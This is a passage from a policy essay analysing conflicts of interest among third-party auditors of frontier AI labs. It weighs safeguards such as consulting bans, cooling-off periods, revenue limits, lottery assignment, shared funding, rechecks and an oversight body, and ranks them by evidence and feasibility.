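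A large firm such as Accenture could copy the banks by giving its assessors separate managers and letting salespeople contact them only with a compliance officer present. A small evaluator would struggle to do this. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff. If only three people at such a firm understand how a model might hide its intentions, the product team and the assessment team will both need them. However well a firm separates its staff, its owners still profit from both the products and the assessments.

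Banning assessors from consulting for labs they audit is simpler, because outsiders only have to find out whether the assessor sold the lab anything else. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, says evaluators working inside labs should have no other significant commercial business with them. Researchers studying company audits found no consistent sign that consulting income made the audits worse, but every auditor they studied also depended on the client for the audit fee.

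A broad ban on consulting and joint research could exclude the people who know most about a lab's safeguards, since they often gained that knowledge through joint research with the lab. A narrower rule could require assessors to give up paid consulting for any lab they audit, but let them do joint research as long as they don't judge the safeguards they worked on. Apollo, for example, could still assess how OpenAI monitors its models, while another group assessed the training methods that Apollo had helped to test. This would cost more, because the lab would have to give two groups access.

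### Shares and job offers

Financial auditors have long been banned from owning shares in the companies they audit. Bank analysts gave more favourable ratings to shares that their employers' funds owned, which suggests that ownership influences ratings, though it doesn't show how much a ban would help.

Brundage and colleagues would ban direct shareholdings only for lead auditors and let other team members keep shares they disclose. Under that rule, a junior tester with $2 million of a lab's shares could still run the tests that the lead auditor relies on. Apollo already excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from any evaluation of it, so at least one specialist evaluator has found a stricter rule workable.

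Indirect holdings matter much less than direct ones. Someone with $100,000 in an index fund that has 1% of its money in a lab has $1,000 at stake. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting existing rules on auditors' investments to such cases. Former employees who can't yet sell their shares in a private lab could explain how its systems work but leave the design and scoring of tests to others.

A ban should also cover shares in rival labs. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, rules out control by the lab being assessed but not expressly by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. US heart associations have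 a rule for similar conflicts among the experts who write their treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

#### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is meant to reduce the influence of old friendships and future jobs. Bak-Coleman reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic before its share sale involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. The question on the AEF-1 checklist is only whether evaluators currently work for the lab, so METR could correctly answer "No". Another contributor had recently left OpenAI before working on METR's report on four labs, including OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention this. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Neither METR case shows that anyone softened a finding.

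Little evidence exists on how well cooling-off periods work. The closest evidence comes from US audit firms, where replacing the partner in charge made little difference to audit quality. In AI, a long cooling-off period could also exclude many of the people who understand labs' systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who recently left a lab could work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, but not lead it.

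An auditor could get around this rule by naming a respectable person as lead while the former employee did all the work. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rule. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

People who leave an evaluator for a lab are harder to regulate. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an audit firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. If a similar rule covered every new recruit, a lab could get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring one of its testers. A rule that applied to the individual rather than the evaluator would be safer. Anyone who started discussing a job with a lab would have to report it and stop work on that lab's assessment, and a colleague would review what they had already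 done. This would cost little and cover the case that Bak-Coleman describes.

### Limits on revenue from one client

Limiting the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from any one client reduces how much the auditor loses by upsetting that client. The 10% and 15% thresholds that accountants use are only conventions, and Brundage and colleagues say the right level for AI is not obvious.

Suppose an auditor works only for the six companies that signed the White House Accord, and each pays it $3 million a year. Each client then provides 16.7% of the auditor's $18 million income, which exceeds a 15% limit on income from any one client. To meet that limit, the auditor would have to earn another $2 million elsewhere, bringing its income to $20 million. To meet a 10% limit, it would have to earn $12 million elsewhere, bringing its income to $30 million.

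This example is generous because it assumes that one auditor works for all six companies and that all pay the same. The table shows how much harder the limits are to meet in other cases.

| Clients | Largest client's share with no other income | Other income needed for a 15% limit | Other income needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six companies paying $3 million each | 16.7% | $2 million | $12 million |
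| Five paying $3 million and one paying $6 million | 28.6% | $19 million | $39 million |
| Two paying $3 million each | 50% | $14 million | $24 million |

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client, or that auditors could also take on smaller AI companies or other kinds of work. A new specialist firm will depend entirely on its first client, so the limit could start high and fall over several years. Otherwise the rule would favour large general firms, which can meet it easily but may know less about how models misbehave.

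A limit that counts only cash would also miss free tokens. If an evaluator receives $10 million from donors and uses $3 million worth of free tokens from a lab, the lab provides 23% of the evaluator's resources but none of its revenue. The limit should count the tokens at their market price.

### Contracts with a right to publish

When evaluators negotiate separately, a lab can choose one that accepts a short test and lets the lab veto publication. A standard contract would give every evaluator the same minimum terms, so the lab would gain less by shopping around. Brundage and colleagues cite research suggesting that publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality, but the evidence is limited.

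These safeguards would let the lab correct factual errors and respond to draft conclusions at set points. The auditor would record the lab's objections and how the auditor dealt with them. An arbitrator could settle disputes about confidential information. If the lab published only a summary, the auditor would have to confirm that it was fair.

AI assessments can contain information that is dangerous to publish, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards. That justifies removing or delaying the details, but rarely justifies hiding the conclusion. Assessors can disclose that a safeguard failed without explaining how to defeat it.

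A right to publish doesn't help if the assessment ends before there is anything to publish. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker that would show each lab's lead auditor and the latest audit conclusions. If the tracker also listed every assessment on the day it began, labs could no longer withdraw unnoticed, as companies were able to do with METR's report on four labs.

Evaluators who need work may still accept worse terms, but the December deadline gives them some bargaining power, because six companies need auditors and there are few specialists. If the main evaluators all insisted on the same contract, a lab that refused it would have trouble finding an expert replacement.

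### Guaranteed access

Evaluators would still depend on labs for access, no matter who paid them. Suppose a public fund pays every evaluator $500,000, whatever the evaluator finds. The lab still decides whether next year's evaluator gets two weeks with a released model, or three months with unreleased models and the staff who built them. Early access helps evaluators publish important research, recruit staff and attract donations, so they still have a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. Choosing the evaluator by lottery doesn't remove that reason, because the lab can cooperate more with some evaluators than with others.

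A better remedy would give every qualified assessor the right to the same access and have someone else enforce it. The law already helps financial auditors this way, because a listed company that withholds important records can't get a clean audit opinion.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels and check more for themselves at the higher ones, using records, staff interviews and the model's internal workings. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, roughly the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and level 2 soon for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. If buyers and insurers came to expect level 2, refusing access would put a lab at a disadvantage, because its audit could only reach level 1.

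Labs can reasonably object that every additional person with access makes a model easier for a rival or foreign government to steal. Security measures can reduce this risk. For example, assessors could work on the lab's premises, and only some of them could see the most sensitive information. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also suggests letting assessors work in secure test environments or analyse encrypted data.

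No close parallel in another field shows whether guaranteed access would reduce bias. The hidden-goal experiment suggests that access improves accuracy, but assessors with plenty of access can still produce little of value. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this concern about the labs' recent promises.

### Letting a third party choose the assessor

When a third party assigns assessors, they can't win the next contract by being lenient. The evidence from Gujarat is strong, but it comes from several changes made together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of assignment.

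Gujarat's auditors all measured the same kinds of pollution, while AI evaluators specialise. SecureBio knows about biological risks and Apollo about deception, so a lottery between them would often pick the wrong one. A regulator or fund could instead hold a separate lottery for each type of risk, among groups it had already judged competent. For some risks there might be only one or two qualified groups, so a lottery would achieve little.

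Letting a lab veto even one evaluator would give it back much of its influence. Suppose four evaluators qualify and a lottery picks one, so each has a 25% chance. If the lab can reject one before the draw, the evaluator it likes least has no chance and the others each have a 33% chance. Evaluators then have a reason not to be the strictest. A lab should be able to object only for specific reasons, such as poor security or ties to a competitor, and someone else should decide whether the objection is valid.

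According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to assess a model and often get only days. An evaluator chosen after the model was ready could spend much of that time on security checks and learning how the lab's systems work. The lottery should therefore assign an evaluator to a lab for several years, before anyone knows which models it will test.

Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate after a set period, so that they don't grow too close to a lab. But each change brings in a team that knows less and exposes the lab's secrets to more people. Over six years, yearly rotation would give six organisations detailed knowledge of a lab's defences, while three-year terms would give it to only two. Making those terms non-renewable would also remove the hope of being rehired. The new team could join a few months before the old one left, which would preserve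 some knowledge and let the new team review the old one's work.

Models also change after an assessment. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a series of interviews with people who assess AI systems, warns that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the lab changes something important. That works best if an assessor watches the lab continuously, which is another reason not to rotate assessors too often. However, less frequent rotation also gives assessors more time to form friendships at the lab.

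The EU could try third-party assignment first. The European Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and by June 2026 it had appointed the AI Act's scientific panel, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

### Paying through a fund or an insurer

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading lab would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, when they wrote, leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with what large listed companies pay for their financial audits.

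An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would organise the first contributions, and philanthropists could add more. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected way for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which might qualify for the fund's money.

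Central payment was part of the successful package in Gujarat, but the fund would face problems that the experiment didn't:

- Capital spending is a poor measure of a lab's size, because some labs rent much of their computing. Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI, for example, so OpenAI's contribution might be too small. A charge based on all the computing a lab uses, owned or rented, would be fairer.
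- If contributions are voluntary, labs can stop paying when they dislike the results. The PCAOB avoids this problem with compulsory fees.
- A fund that depends on all the labs has little reason to favour any one of them, but it might avoid findings that embarrass the whole industry.

Brundage and colleagues discuss similar funds, some run by regulators, and the option of having business customers or insurers pay for assessments. An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants to know how likely they are, so it has less reason than a lab to want a flattering report.

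However, an insurer has little financial reason to assess losses accurately beyond the most it could have to pay. If a policy covers losses up to $500 million, a $1 billion disaster and a $100 billion disaster would cost the insurer the same. No policy would fully cover the risks that worry people most. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be more useful for accidents in the everyday use of AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Two of the paper's many co-authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from a larger role for insurers.

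Brundage and colleagues conclude there is too little evidence to recommend any of these ways of paying. They call for urgent research and want progress by the end of 2026, but the Accord has no rule on payment.

### Repeating an assessor's work

An assessor who expects someone to repeat the tests has less to gain from softening the results. The Gujarat package also included rechecks, and their effect seemed to spread to plants outside the package.

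The number of rechecks needed depends on how much assessors stand to lose. In the earlier example of an audit firm, leniency was profitable unless the chance of exposure was at least 18%. If a recheck catches a softened result half the time, a second assessor would have to recheck 36% of reports to reach that threshold. If the firm also lost its accreditation when exposed, and this doubled its total loss, rechecking 18% would be enough.

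Rechecking is harder for AI models than it was in Gujarat, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 5% of attempts, and two honest assessors each try 100 times. One might easily see two failures and the other eight. The second assessor should therefore look for differences too large to be chance, or for results from the first assessor that are repeatedly more favourable. The lab would also have to keep an exact copy of the model and its settings, or the two assessors might be testing different systems.

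A second team could start by rescoring a random sample of recorded answers, which would cost less than rechecking everything and needs no new access to the model. Someone other than the lab or the first assessor should choose and pay that team, or it will have the same reasons to be lenient.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor repeat a whole audit with equivalent access. They also want labs, donors, investors and insurers to fund public reports on audit quality, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks labs to use several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree. Readers could learn from those disagreements even before formal rechecks exist.

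### An oversight body for auditors

An oversight body could address pressures that the other rules miss, because it could inspect an auditor's work whatever the reason for suspicion. Evidence from the PCAOB's inspections of foreign auditors is moderately encouraging.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly. Governments would have final approval of its standards, but it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with labs for staff.

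The main risk is dependence on one government, through which the PCAOB recently lost part of its budget and most of its board. Brundage and colleagues would give several governments the power to appoint and remove board members, draw money from several sources and reserve a significant share of seats for people from outside both AI and auditing. That would protect the body from any single government, but the body would take longer to set up, and governments that compete over AI might not agree on who should see their companies' secrets.

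Accreditation of assessors could start sooner. In the Fathom interviews, Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, says he would build it first, because clients can't tell which assessors are competent. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" today. An accreditor that demanded complete independence would therefore have almost nobody to accredit. It could instead set minimum rules now and announce when they would become stricter. Both interviewees could gain business if assessment became a formal profession.

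#### Agreeing on standards

Inspectors need a standard, and if it is weak, even careful inspection can be pointless. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites as an example a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Evals-Consensus, an initiative on evaluation practices, has tried to find standards that different groups can accept. It used the Delphi method, in which participants typically answer questions over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. It registered its plan in advance and sought participants from government, academia, industry and evaluation practice, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Its first guidance, published in June 2026 after a public consultation, recommends shared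 practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations.

In a 2026 Delphi study of evaluation practices with 121 participants in four groups, auditors and labs judged some practices differently. If a standard includes only practices that every group accepts, labs can block those they find most uncomfortable, and auditors can block those that would expose poor work. An oversight body could instead adopt the agreed practices as a minimum, decide on the disputed ones itself, and publish how each group voted.

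### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks the safeguards by strength of evidence, then by feasibility. "Strong" means a randomised experiment included the safeguard, even if only as part of a package. "Moderate" means studies comparing similar groups support it. "Mixed" means such studies have conflicting results, and "weak" means the evidence is mostly professional practice or a few examples. The feasibility ratings are rough judgements about what labs and assessors could do by the end of 2027.

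A lab doesn't have to adopt the safeguards in this order. One that hires an auditor this month could accept a standard contract and exclude shareholders from the audit team, while an oversight body would probably need legislation. Guaranteed access ranks low because nobody has tested it in a comparable field. But several of the higher-ranked safeguards would achieve little without it, since even a well-chosen, well-paid assessor can't report on a model that the lab won't let them see.

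| Rank | Safeguard | Pressure it reduces | Evidence from other fields | Feasibility in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat checks by a second assessor | Leniency that nobody would notice | Strong, as part of a package | Medium: can start with rescoring recorded answers |
| 2 | Assignment by a third party | Hope of being rehired | Strong, as part of a package | Medium: needs labs' consent or a law, and enough specialists |
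| 3 | Payment from a shared fund | Fees from the assessed lab | Strong, as part of a package | Low to medium: labs could stop paying a voluntary fund |
| 4 | Firewalls | Sales of advice or software to labs | Moderate | High at large firms, low at small ones |
| 5 | Oversight body | Careless or lenient audits in general | Moderate | Low in the US until Congress acts |
| 6 | Consulting ban | Consulting income and self-review | Mixed | High for paid advice, lower for joint research |
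| 7 | Standard contract with a right to publish | Suppressed findings | Weak | High |
| 8 | Equity ban | Gains from a rising share price | Weak | High for lead auditors, medium for whole teams |
| 9 | Guaranteed access | Access dependence | Weak | Medium: promises are easy, but enforcement needs a law |
| 10 | Cooling-off periods | Old loyalties and future jobs | Weak | Medium with exceptions for narrow technical work |
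| 11 | Revenue limit | Dependence on one client | Weak | Low for specialists at 10% or 15% |
| 12 | Payment by insurers | Fees from the assessed lab | Weak | Low for catastrophic risks |
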